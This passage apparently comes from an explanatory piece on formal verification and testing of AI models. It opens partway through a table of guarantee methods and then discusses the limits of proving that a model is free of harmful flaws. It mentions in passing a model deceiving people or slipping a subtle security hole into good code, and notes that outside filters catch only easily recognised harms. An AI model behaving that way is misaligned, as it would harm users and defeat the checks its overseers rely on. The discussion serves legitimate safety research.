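| Compact proof | The model is right on at least 95.3 percent of inputs | The definition of a right answer, and how much weight each input gets |
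| Approximate listing of safe regions | With a stated probability, the property holds in these regions | The property, and the set of inputs under study |
| Random testing | With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is below 3 in a million | A judge that recognises failures, and the distribution of test inputs |

No method could guarantee that a network satisfies every property, because some properties contradict each other, such as always answering in English and never answering in English. Someone has to specify which properties matter. To claim that a model has no harmful flaw of any class, they would need a definition of "harmful" that covers harms nobody has imagined.

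Developers can come closer by specifying an outcome instead of a cause. A proof that a model never issues a command to delete a backup would rule out such commands whether they came from deception, confusion or an unnamed failure. But developers could also block a command this easy to recognise with a filter outside the model. Proofs about the network would be more valuable for harms that a filter can't recognise, such as a subtle security hole in otherwise good code, but those harms are also the hardest to define as a property to prove.
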